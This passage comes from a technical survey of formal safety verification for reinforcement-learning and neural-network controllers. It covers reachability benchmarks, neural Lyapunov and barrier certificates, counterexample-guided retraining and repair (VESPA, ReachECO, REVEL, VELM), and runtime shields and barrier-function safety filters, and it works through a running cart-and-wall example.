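A correct proof can cover fewer cases than the safety rule requires. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the rule must hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose after each advisory, but the tools check it only for a fixed way of choosing. At an initial descent rate of 22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

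The result also depends on when the controller is assumed to update its action. Three of the tools model an action held until the next decision, whereas the fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates. The first three proved that a single-pendulum controller gets within its limits in time, but immrax found a run in which it does not. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops.

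Progress has slowed. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, covered the same 12 benchmarks with five tools. A year later, all of the tools except NNV returned, and Sasaki and colleagues found essentially the same verdicts for those four. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. No network in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons. Only two benchmark descriptions, docking and navigation, mention reinforcement learning. In most of the others that name a training method, the network was trained to imitate another controller.

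These times limit how many candidates an evolutionary search can check with reachability analysis. At 8 seconds per proof, checking 50,000 candidates would take 4.6 days on one machine, while checking one elite in each of 1,000 generations would take just over two hours. At the 412 seconds CORA took for the standard navigation controller, those 1,000 checks would take almost five days. CORA took only 2 seconds for the robust navigation controller, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, so how a policy is trained can matter as much to proof time as which tool checks it.

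### A second network as the proof

Reachability analysis gets harder as the horizon grows. A certificate avoids this problem because its conditions involve only one step, no matter how long the run is. Linear controllers often have simple quadratic certificates, but a neural policy may need a more complicated function. A *neural certificate* is a second network V trained to act as a Lyapunov or barrier function.

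Training makes V satisfy its conditions only at sampled states, so a guarantee requires a verifier to prove that they hold over the whole region. Marzari and colleagues therefore argue that learned certificates shift the burden of verification instead of removing it.

An influential example is *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), which studied the same docking spacecraft, with the same speed limit, at shorter range. The policy had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate had two of 30. The certificate combines safety and arrival in three conditions:

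- V is at most 1 at every start state.
- V is greater than 1 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is at most 1 and the craft has not yet docked, V falls by at least a fixed amount ε at the next step.

These work like the conditions on Verdier and Mazo's combined function, except that V falls in steps instead of continuously.

The third condition involves the certificate at the current state, the policy, and the certificate at the next state, so the verifier has to handle 60 + 40 + 60 = 160 ReLU units. Docking took about 50 steps in simulation. Copying the policy once per step would need about 2,000 units, and the proof would still cover only those 50 steps.

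Mandal and colleagues trained the policy and certificate together and used the verifier Marabou to look for states that violate one of the certificate's conditions. When it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and trained again, for up to 12 hours. They tried this for start positions up to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m from the target along each axis, with five runs for each distance. The basic method produced one verified certificate, for the 1 m region.

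*Filtering*, one of two changes that made the method practical, fixes the value of V by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, so the network only has to learn the states in between. With filtering, all five runs for the 2 m region succeeded, taking two hours on average, and the method worked for regions up to 3 m.

*Composition* then divides the journey into stages. The first controller and certificate cover a small region around the target. The second pair only has to bring the craft from a larger region into the first one, where the first controller takes over, and each later stage extends the region in the same way. Five stages covered starts up to 11 m away, with a total time of a little over 5.7 hours. The proof applies to the sequence of controllers with its switching rule, not to any single network used alone.

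The guarantee that the craft eventually docks is also weaker in practice than it sounds, because the required decrease ε was only 10⁻⁷ per step. If the lowest value of V is 0, the proof allows ten million steps before docking. The safety guarantee holds however slowly V falls, but it applies to a model that moves in discrete steps, so a separate argument must cover the time between decisions.

### Neural certificates since 2024

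Verifiers have since improved at checking such conditions. Li and colleagues show how to give α,β-CROWN the policy, plant and certificate as one function. The tool can split the state space into regions and process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. Changing from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually takes only a few lines of code.

Their example requires, over a square region,

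$$V(x') - V(x) + 0.1\,V(x) < 10^{-6},$$

where x′ is the state after x. The small number on the right is necessary because the left side is exactly zero at the target, so no verifier could prove that it is negative there. As a result, the condition does not show that V reaches zero. V shrinks by 10% per step, plus at most 10⁻⁶, so it can settle at up to 10⁻⁵. Even this holds only for runs that stay inside the square, which needs its own proof.

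Other work deals with disturbances. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function that must decrease under every disturbance within a state-dependent limit. According to the paper, the available verification method often determines the choice of network, which is why some earlier work used networks of only two layers. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller with a dissipativity certificate, which limits how strongly disturbances can affect the system. In their experiments, the certified region was up to 78 times as large as the one from a method using matrix inequalities.

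*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends certificates from a single plant to systems of several connected parts. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) proposes repairing a certificate locally at deployment instead of keeping it fixed.

### Policies that choose at random

All these proofs assume that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, instead train a network that assigns a probability to each action, and the action is drawn at random from those probabilities. The usual final layer, softmax, gives every action a probability above zero, so a hard constraint has to hold for every possible sequence of actions. For example, if a cart can choose to accelerate at every decision, there is some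 possible run in which it keeps accelerating until it hits the wall.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. They divide the continuous states into a finite number of regions. For each region, they compute the lowest and highest probability the network gives each action there, and the region each action can lead to. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities.

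Suppose a simplified model of the cart has two safe regions, "far" from the wall and "near" it. From near, the probability of a crash at the next step is between 1% and 5%, and otherwise the cart returns to far. From far, it moves to near with a probability between 20% and 40%, and otherwise stays. Let u_k be the highest possible probability of a crash within k steps. Taking the worst value in each range gives

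$$u_{k+1}(\text{near})=0.05+0.95\,u_k(\text{far}),\qquad u_{k+1}(\text{far})=0.4\,u_k(\text{near})+0.6\,u_k(\text{far}).$$

Both start at zero, and after three steps the limit is 6.9% from near and 3.2% from far. After 100 steps, the limit from far is about 76%, but the true figure would be about 15% if the true probabilities were at the bottom of their ranges everywhere. Wide ranges can therefore make the result useless. Bacci and Parker split regions where the network's probabilities vary a lot. They use sampled states to decide where to cut and mixed-integer programming to compute the new ranges.

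Unlike a statistical certificate, this guarantee holds for every start state and has no confidence level, because it is not calculated from a random sample of runs. The method needs an explicit model of the plant, and it assumes a finite set of actions, a fixed time horizon, and a deterministic plant.

An engineer can also remove the randomness by making the policy always take its most probable action at deployment, and can then use reachability tools and certificates to check it against a hard constraint. But removing the randomness changes the policy's behaviour, so its average reward during training may no longer reflect how well it performs.

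## Refining a policy by reinforcement learning and checking it again

A proof about a policy refers to particular numbers. The network that stopped the cart near 9 m in the previous section was

$$a = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(p+2v-8)+\mathrm{ReLU}(p+2v-11).$$

Suppose further training rewards the cart for stopping closer to the wall and raises the constant 8 to 8.95. From rest and without disturbance, the cart now settles at 9.95 m, so a simulation of this case still shows no collision. With a steady forward push of 0.1 m/s², it creeps towards 10.05 m and hits the wall. The old proof is still correct, but it applies only to the network as it was before this training.

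Rounding can have the same effect. With a constant of 8.8, the cart settles at 9.8 m, or 9.9 m with the push. If an engineer rounds the constant to the nearest half to save memory, it becomes 9, and the cart settles at the wall.

Crossover can do worse, even when both parents choose the same action in every state. For example, the parents can be two copies of the original network, with the hidden units of the second copy listed in reverse order. A child that inherits its first unit from the second copy and its second unit from the first copy has ReLU(p + 2v − 11) twice and no braking unit, so it accelerates until it crashes.

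An edit that preserves every action can still change what a verifier can prove. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) pruned redundant branches from decision trees without changing any decision. The average number of steps their verifier could prove still fell from 64.1 to 63.5, because rounding errors depend on the tree's layout.

An engineer who keeps training a policy after verifying it can verify each new version from scratch, reuse the parts of the old proof that the change did not affect, or restrict the changes so that each new version takes little computation to verify.

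### Training from the states where the proof failed

König and colleagues verify every new policy from scratch, but use each failed proof to guide the next round of training. In their decision trees, each branch compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf holds one action.

The verifier does not have to approximate a policy in this form. Suppose a tree accelerates the cart at +1 m/s² below 6 m and brakes at −2 m/s² at 6 m and beyond. The cart may be anywhere between 5.8 and 6.2 m, moving at 2 to 2.2 m/s. The verifier cuts this box at 6 m. VESPA does not model disturbances. Without them, the lower piece moves to 6.93 to 7.23 m at 2.5 to 2.7 m/s, and the upper piece moves to 6.75 to 7.05 m at 1 to 1.2 m/s. The cut is exact, so only the plant step introduces error.

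The drawback is that the number of boxes can grow quickly. A tree of depth 7, the size used in these experiments, can have 128 leaves, so a single step can split one box into as many as 128 pieces. The verifier drops any box that lies inside another box with the same action, since the larger box already covers it, but it never merges two boxes into a larger one.

VESPA records the actions that led to each box. When a box crosses the safety limit, VESPA runs the plant equations backwards through those actions to find earlier states to train from. The following run of the cart shows why VESPA has to go back several steps.

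| Steps before the violation | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Action taken (m/s²) | Stopping point under full braking (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.05 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 9.3 | 2 | −2 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 8.05 | 3 | −2 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 6.675 | 2.5 | +1 | 8.24 |

One or two steps before the violation, the crash was already unavoidable, so training from those states could not teach the policy to avoid it. Three steps before, the cart could still have braked in time.

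VESPA goes back a fixed number of steps and does not check whether a safety violation can still be avoided from the states it finds. It went back 10 steps in the first task below, a number chosen after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14. In the second task it went back 200 steps, which was the whole run.

Half of the new training episodes then start from these traced-back regions and half from the usual start states:

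$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{mix}} = (1-q)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \frac{q}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{U}(b_i),\qquad q=0.5,$$

where D₀ is the usual distribution of start states, b₁, …, b_m are the traced-back regions and U(b) means an even spread over region b. A tiny region gets as many episodes as a large one. The usual starts are there to keep the policy from forgetting how to handle ordinary runs.

PPO, a policy-gradient method, trains the tree for 100,000 steps with a fresh critic, since the old critic learned from a different mix of states. On the first task, the new tree then replaces the old one only if the verifier proves at least as many steps. On the second, the proof must cover every start state or a larger share of them than before. If the new tree fails this test, VESPA discards it and trains the old one again with a different random seed. The verified result therefore never gets worse, although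 the reward can. SMC-ES also feeds counterexamples back into its search, but it replays each scenario from the beginning.

### What the counterexamples added

The first task is CartPole, here verified over 200 steps. The second is MountainCarContinuous, in which a weak car must swing back and forth to get out of a valley and reach the goal within 200 steps. König and colleagues call a policy for this task "safe" if the car provably arrives in time. This is a bounded reachability property, and the task sets no hard constraint on where the car may go.

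For comparison, they ran the same loop with the same acceptance test but started every episode from the usual start states.

| Measure | Before | After, usual starts only | After, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average verified steps, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| CartPole: average return, out of 500 | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| MountainCar: runs ending in a full proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
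| MountainCar: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, the counterexamples mainly saved time. VESPA reached 85 verified steps after two rounds, while the comparison loop needed ten. No policy was verified for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 VESPA runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, so the averages are lower bounds. Earlier verifiers for tree policies had verified only 10 steps on this task. Even so, 93 steps is less than two seconds of balancing at CartPole's usual 50 decisions a second. CORA's proof covered 500 CartPole steps, but for a neural controller with a different rule and set of start states.

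The average return fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest this is because training episodes ended by step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. But the comparison loop had the same limit and lost only 19 points. The rest of the loss must come from starting half the episodes in unusual states, which also left those episodes less time to run.

On MountainCar, the loop usually ended with a proof even without counterexamples, in 46 of 60 runs, compared with 53 of 60 for VESPA. Across the 60 matched pairs of runs, both versions ended with a proof in 42, only VESPA did in 11, and only the comparison did in 4. If the counterexamples made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time, so the evidence that they helped here is weaker than the totals suggest.

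Some of the counterexamples were also false alarms. This hardly matters for MountainCar, because in a separate check of the original policies, 98.6% of the start regions without a proof contained a real run that missed the goal. For CartPole, however, the researchers took 21 cases in which the verifier had reported a first violation, cut the responsible part of the start set into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of the 21 cases, every smaller box passed the step at which the verifier had reported the violation. The original 63.8 steps therefore partly reflect how coarse the verifier is. Some of the improvement may come from policies that are easier to verify rather than safer, though the final proofs are valid either way.

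### A near-perfect score and 27 verified steps

In CartPole, a policy earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the reward completely covers the safety rule. A high score still doesn't guarantee that a policy will pass verification. König and colleagues picked six policies with an average return of at least 490 out of 500 and tried to verify them. None passed for 200 steps, and for one of them the verifier could prove safety for only the first 27 steps.

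A failed proof can be a false alarm, so they also searched for real failures and found them in two of the six trees. One of these trees failed from 12 of 100 million random start states, which a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss. That tree would also qualify for a statistical certificate with a limit of one violation in a million, even though it breaks the hard constraint.

A reinforcement learner has the same difficulty as the tester. It would encounter one of those failures about once in eight million ordinary episodes, far too rarely to learn from it. Training from counterexamples is most useful for such failures.

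### Repairing single cells instead of retraining

PPO changes the policy everywhere to fix it in a few places, as the drop in CartPole's return illustrates. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which overwrites the learned policy's action only where the proof fails. ReachECO needs a controller that divides the state space into a finite grid of cells and takes one fixed action in each. The paper uses networks that can be trained by gradient descent and also expressed exactly as digital circuits. These networks round their inputs and outputs from the start, so the verified circuit is the one that runs, with no later rounding step to invalidate the proof.

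The repair works as follows:

1. Run reachability analysis until some box leads to an unsafe state, or to a state already known to be lost.
2. Look for another action that keeps every successor of that box safe. If there is none, go back one step and look for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
3. Store all the choices that work. A constraint solver then picks one action per cell so that every stored requirement holds, preferring actions close to the original ones.
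4. Write the new actions into the controller and resume the analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

For the cart run in the table above, this search would reject the states one and two steps before the violation and intervene at the state three steps before it. VESPA would reach that state only if someone had set its fixed number of steps high enough.

Step 3 needs a solver because two failures may require different actions in the same cell. If the solver cannot satisfy both requirements, the search goes further back in time for one of the failures.

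Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe in the model and that the procedure always terminates. They also prove that it finds a repair whenever one exists, provided the search tries the necessary actions, the verifier's over-approximations are tight enough to confirm the repair, and the solver does not time out. Fine-tuning on counterexamples has no comparable guarantee and may run forever without success.

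The third result is hard to use in full because, with 11 possible actions, a search 11 steps deep has up to 285 billion action sequences. For the largest start region in their cruise-control task, the researchers therefore limited the search to full braking. Storing lost states, from which no action can prevent a crash, also saves time. On a smaller start region, this cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds, and supplying the exact set of lost states in advance cut it to 3 seconds.

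| Task | Controllers certified | Time | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 5 of 5, for all time | 19 s on average | 12.6% on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3, until docked | 15 to 65 min | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Car among obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 s | 39 |

In the cruise-control task, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repair, so making the controller safe did not reduce its performance. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller on its failures also produced a certified controller, but it required the exact set of lost states and changed 97% of the cells. Given the same set, ReachECO changed 8%. Another method, STLGym, fine-tuned a neural controller for 200,000 steps without that set, and every resulting controller was unsafe in at least one sampled run.

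The most impressive result is on the docking task, which comes from the competition for closed-loop verifiers described in the previous section. No tool there has proved the full benchmark. Kresse and colleagues started from a larger region and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps. However, they verified their own grid-based controllers, not the competition's network, so the benchmark remains open. Their success suggests that choosing a policy form that suits the verifier can matter more than improving the verifier.

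One of the three docking controllers broke the speed limit in about a quarter of sampled runs before the repair, and changing less than 0.001% of its cells fixed it. Another needed no repair. On the obstacle course, the original controller had no violations in 1,000 sampled runs, but the analysis reported one at the third step. The repair changed 39 cells, some of them in places that sampled runs almost never reach. Kresse and colleagues cannot say whether the changes corrected rare failures or were needed only because the analysis is conservative.

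VESPA and ReachECO were tested on different tasks, so their results do not show which is better. ReachECO can only change actions in particular cells, which suits a policy that is already nearly safe. VESPA can learn different behaviour over the whole run, as MountainCar requires, but it is not guaranteed to succeed.

### Reusing what the change did not touch

Step 4 of ReachECO reuses part of the old proof. The reachable set at time step 30, for example, depends only on the actions in cells that the system entered before then. If a repair changes a cell that the system first enters at time step 30, all the sets up to that time step remain valid and the verifier can continue from there. A gradient update to an ordinary neural network usually changes the action almost everywhere, including at the start, so the verifier can't rely on any of the old sets.

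*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024), an earlier paper, tried to reduce the computation needed for repeated verification of ordinary networks. Its abstract presents "incremental verification" as reusing information from earlier verification runs. The procedure in the paper divides the time horizon into stretches, encloses the states at the end of each stretch in a box, and starts the next stretch from that box. This is more modest than the abstract suggests, because the reuse is between stretches of one proof and not between an old policy and a new one.

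This still makes training much faster. The training loss includes the verifier's bounds, so the computer has to calculate gradients through every step of the closed loop that it bounds together. With stretches, those are only the last few steps. In a lane-following task with a 20-step horizon, 20 rounds of training on one start region took 25 seconds instead of 186. The bounds are somewhat less precise, because each new box loses the same information as the cart's boxes did.

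Wu and colleagues carry a list of difficult start regions from one policy to the next. They begin with a network trained by an existing safe reinforcement learning method, and train it to be provably safe for one step, then two, and so on. At each stage they store the regions that come close to a violation and include them in all later training, because making a policy safe at step 40 can make it unsafe at step 10. If some start states still have no proof at the end, they fine-tune a separate copy of the network for those states. The deployed controller then selects a network based on where the run begins.

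The method proved safety for 80 steps of lane following, 50 steps of avoiding moving vehicles, 50 steps of flying a simplified drone in two dimensions and 15 steps (0.3 seconds) of flying a full one. The best existing methods reached between 4 and 14 steps. On the full drone, a single network covered only 75% of the start regions, so the extra networks were essential. In tests, the policies also stayed safe for 500 steps from all ten million sampled starts, though this does not prove safety from every possible start. In lane following, safety reduced the average reward to 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative.

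All of these proofs are about a small ReLU network, with two layers of 6 to 16 units, that imitates the plant. The researchers assume that the network behaves exactly like the plant, so the proofs do not account for any difference between them.

### Training a network that the proof does not mention

The invariant is the part of a proof most likely to remain valid after the policy changes. For the cart, the set I of states from which it can still stop does not depend on any network. A controller can therefore use the network's action whenever the next state is certain to be in I, and brake otherwise. Gradient updates to the network cannot invalidate the proof for this controller, because the proof does not refer to the network's weights.

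Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, built a training method called REVEL on this idea. Its policies have the form

$$h(s)=\begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if every possible next state after } f(s) \text{ lies in } \varphi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where f is a neural network, g is a simple symbolic controller and φ is an invariant that proves g safe. In the cart's case, g is full braking and φ is I. The network with the constant 8.95, which let a steady push carry the cart into the wall, would be harmless in this arrangement because g would replace its action near the wall.

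A fixed g and φ can hold the network back, so REVEL improves them during training in a three-part cycle:

- **Lift.** Train the network f to imitate the current symbolic controller g. The combined policy is safe because g and φ are unchanged.
- **Update.** Improve f with ordinary policy gradients. The combined policy is still safe, for the same reason.
- **Project.** Find a new symbolic controller that behaves as much like the combined policy as possible, and prove it safe with a new invariant.

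Only the last part needs a verifier, and the verifier never has to examine a network. The symbolic controllers are piecewise linear: they divide the state space into regions and apply a linear rule in each. REVEL refines such a controller by splitting a region in two and fitting a new rule to each half. Before each fitting step, it proves that every rule with coefficients in certain ranges is safe, then keeps the new coefficients within those ranges. A proof normally covers one exact policy, but it can cover a range of policies if the verifier treats their coefficients as unknowns and the range is small enough for the proof to succeed.

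Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks. DDPG and CPO, a method designed for safe exploration, each violated the safety rule during training on eight of the tasks. REVEL is safe by construction, and on four tasks it clearly outperformed a version that kept its original symbolic controller. On eight of the ten, searching for new symbolic controllers took most of the training time, 87% on average. In the most extreme case, the search took about seven hours and the network updates took 16 minutes. Verifying networks directly would have been worse, since the best tools at the time could not verify a single network from these tasks within half an hour.

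An engineer using REVEL must supply two things by hand: an initial symbolic controller with a proof of safety, and a piecewise-linear model that bounds everything the plant could do.

VELM, a later method from Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, removes the second requirement by learning the plant's equations from data. It fits formulas built from operations such as products and sines, then adds an error margin as large as the worst mismatch in the data. Next, it approximates the network by a linear controller whose coefficients change at each time step, proves that controller safe in the learned model, and uses it to override the network during further training. VELM repeats this as the network improves and refits the model when new data contradict it. The first policy has no protection because there is no model yet, and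 later guarantees hold only if the real plant stays within the error margin. In Wang and Zhu's experiments, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than an earlier method with a learned neural model.

### Which methods could follow an evolutionary stage

None of these five papers starts from an evolved policy. Their requirements still determine what an engineer could hand over from an evolutionary search.

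| Method | Starting policy | Plant model |
|---|---|---|
| VESPA (König and colleagues) | Any decision tree that compares one variable at a time | Known equations, no disturbance |
| ReachECO (Kresse and colleagues) | Any controller with one action per grid cell | Known equations with sound bounds |
| Growing horizon (Wu and colleagues) | A pretrained neural network | ReLU network |
| REVEL (Anderson and colleagues) | A symbolic controller with a safety proof | Piecewise-linear worst-case bounds |
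| VELM (Wang and Zhu) | A random network | Learned from data |

The method of Wu and colleagues applies most directly to an evolved neural network, because it starts with a pretrained network. The later steps do not depend on how that network was produced, provided that the verifier supports its architecture. But the network should already be fairly safe, as theirs were.

VESPA does not depend on how its tree was produced, so a tree from genetic programming could enter the loop unchanged. ReachECO could in principle repair the same tree, because the tree's leaves divide the state space into boxes with one action each. The circuit patches in the ReachECO paper are specific to the researchers' own networks, but overwriting the action in part of a leaf would have the same effect.

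REVEL needs a controller and its certificate to start, so it naturally follows methods that evolve the two together, such as Verdier and Mazo's. The controller's formula would have to be piecewise linear, or an engineer would have to approximate it with one that is and prove the approximation safe. An evolved network could also replace f in REVEL or VELM without weakening either guarantee, since neither relies on the network being safe. But the proof would then cover the network only in combination with its symbolic backup.

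Turning an evolved network into a tree for VESPA or ReachECO creates a new policy, so any certificate from the evolutionary stage no longer applies. König and colleagues checked 21 trees that an existing method had extracted from a neural network and found real violations in 20. The conversion should therefore come before the first computationally intensive proof.

The evolutionary search could also use VESPA's acceptance test, since the number of verified steps can rank candidates that all fail the full proof. A CartPole verification takes a median of three minutes on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, checking one elite in each of 1,000 generations would take about two days, and checking all 50,000 candidates more than three months.

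## Runtime shields that block unsafe actions

REVEL and VELM can keep changing a network during training because a simpler controller overrides it near unsafe states. A shield can override any policy in this way, including an unverified one. It checks each action the policy proposes in the current state and substitutes a safe action if the check fails. The safety proof involves only the check, the substitute and the plant model, so one proof can cover all 50,000 candidates of an evolutionary search and every gradient update after it.

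### Checking one action

Suppose the cart is at 5 m, moving at 4 m/s, and ignore gusts for now. Its predicted stopping point under full braking, p + v²/4, is 9 m and must stay below 10 m. The shield calculates how each action would change that stopping point.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Next position (m) | Next speed (m/s) | Predicted stopping point (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6.75 | 3.0 | 9.00 | allowed |
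| −1 | 6.88 | 3.5 | 9.94 | allowed |
| 0 | 7.00 | 4.0 | 11.00 | blocked |
| +1 | 7.13 | 4.5 | 12.19 | blocked |

If the network outputs +1, the shield brakes fully instead. Full braking leaves the stopping point where it was, so a cart that starts with a safe action available always has one, whatever the network outputs. EvoPlan's veto doesn't guarantee this, because the action it substitutes may also break the rule.

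The shield does not ensure arrival, because a network that always brakes also passes every check.

### Solving a game in advance

The cart's rule came from a formula for stopping distance. For a plant with a finite model, a program can compute the rule instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the model permits, then the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the game reaches an unsafe state.

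Let F be the set of safe game states and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows g after observation l and action a. The program computes

$$W_0=F,\qquad W_{i+1}=\{g\in W_i:\ \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a)\in W_i\}$$

until a round removes nothing. The controller can stay safe forever from any state in the final set W. Greenwood and Song's backward search tests one fixed controller, whereas this calculation finds every state from which some controller could succeed. The shield then allows exactly those actions that lead to a state in W.

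One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its position for three seconds after each change. The resulting game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. It also prevents the valve from closing below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank.

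In another experiment, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

The number of states limits this method. Dividing the cart's position and speed into steps of 1 cm and 1 cm/s gives about half a million states. A drone with 12 state variables has a trillion states even if each variable takes only ten values.

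Some shields allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state before training and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, a learner on slippery ground near lava committed a few violations, whereas an unshielded learner kept committing them throughout training. A risk threshold is not a hard constraint, and small risks can add up. If each of 100 decisions carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 63%.

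### Looking ahead to a safe stop

A predictive shield simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback plan, so it does not need to compute the whole safe set in advance. It accepts the action if the simulated trajectory stays safe and ends in a small set of states from which the plant can remain safe indefinitely. For the cart, that set could contain every state in which the cart is short of the wall and not moving forward.

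A shield that predicts further ahead allows more actions but takes more computation at every decision. From 4 m/s, the cart stops moving forward after four decisions if it brakes fully from the start, and after five if it begins with −1. A shield that looks only four decisions ahead therefore blocks −1, although that action is safe.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) use a shield of this kind on a small drone. Their shield also accounts for disturbances by predicting a set of states instead of a single path. If the optimization finds no plan at some step, such a shield can continue with the rest of the last plan that passed.

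The fallback can be much simpler than the policy. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) verifies a collection of linear controllers and a schedule for switching between them. The shield lets the network act as long as the next state stays in a region from which these controllers have a verified path. The paper verifies shields for plants with more than 800 state variables, compared with 12 in the largest closed-loop proofs about neural networks described earlier. But the plants had to be linear, or approximated by linear equations plus an error term, and the guarantee is probabilistic and covers a fixed number of steps.

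### Filters based on barrier functions

For continuous actions, engineers often build a shield from a barrier function h, which must stay nonnegative for the system to remain safe. They usually call it a safety filter. It limits how fast h may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary h = 0, the more slowly it may approach. The filter then chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies this condition.

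For the cart, let h = 10 − p − v²/4, the distance between its stopping point and the wall. While the cart moves forward, the condition becomes

$$a \le -2 + \frac{2\alpha h}{v}.$$

At a distance of 5 m and a speed of 4 m/s, h is 1. With α = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is −1.5 m/s², so the filter changes a proposed +1 m/s² to −1.5 m/s² and leaves a proposed −2 m/s² unchanged. With many actions and constraints, the problem is usually a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

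The condition applies to a single instant, but a digital controller holds its action until the next decision. With α = 3, the cart's limit rises to −0.5. Holding −0.5 for half a second moves the stopping point to 10.45 m, beyond the wall. A filter that updated continuously would have tightened the limit during that half second. For a simple model in which the controller sets velocity directly, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *CBF-RL* that this error becomes negligible as the time step shrinks. They consider time steps of 0.01 s or less typical in simulation, compared with 0.5 s for the cart.

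An effective safety filter can compensate for a poorly trained policy. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), one such driving policy hit the road boundary an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times in four traffic scenarios. With the filter, it had no collisions in any of the five runs per scenario.

### Monitors derived from proofs

Fulton and Platzer take another approach, described in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022). They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control continuous motion, and a theorem prover to prove which actions are safe under a stated model. The conditions in the theorem then become tests that run alongside the policy.

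The *controller monitor* lists the actions that satisfy the theorem, and the policy chooses from that list. The *model monitor* checks whether the plant has just moved as the model predicts. If the cart brakes fully from 4 m/s, its speed half a second later should be between 2.95 and 3.05 m/s, allowing for gusts. A reading of 3.25 m/s would mean the brakes slow the cart at only about 1.5 m/s², so the theorem no longer applies.

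In this example the warning comes too late, because with such weak brakes a cart at 5 m moving at 4 m/s needs 5.33 m to stop. A brake test at low speed, far from the wall, would have revealed the fault in time.

The first version of Fulton and Platzer's shield, from 2018, is provably safe if its model is correct. Their 2019 version starts with several candidate models and requires at least one to be correct at all times. They tested both on adaptive cruise control.

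### Masking, replacing and projecting

A shield that finds an action unsafe also needs a way to choose another. Suppose the cart's network proposes +1 in the state above.

*Replacement* swaps the proposed action for a fallback, here −2, or for a random safe action. *Projection* picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which is about −0.94 if the rule only requires the stopping point to be short of the wall. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the network gives −2, −1, 0 and +1 probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, masking removes 0 and +1, and the probabilities of −2 and −1 become one third and two thirds.

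Projection changes the current action least but can leave the policy with the narrowest range of safe actions afterwards. After projection, the cart's stopping point is almost at the wall, so it must brake fully until it stops. After replacement with −2, any acceleration from −2 to about −0.6 is safe at the next decision.

Krasowski and colleagues ran the first benchmark of all three methods, on a simulated pendulum and a simplified drone. They used five versions of standard reinforcement learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. No shielded learner violated a constraint, but unshielded learners still did after training converged. On average, replacement earned the highest reward and intervened least. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimization problem without a solution.

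The ranking may not carry over to other tasks, because both benchmark tasks only required the controller to stabilize a system with few state variables. The version of masking for continuous actions was also very restrictive, because it could represent the safe actions only as a box with the same centre as the full range. In the cart's state, the safe range runs from −2 to −0.94 and does not contain the centre of the full range, −0.5, so this mask could not be used.

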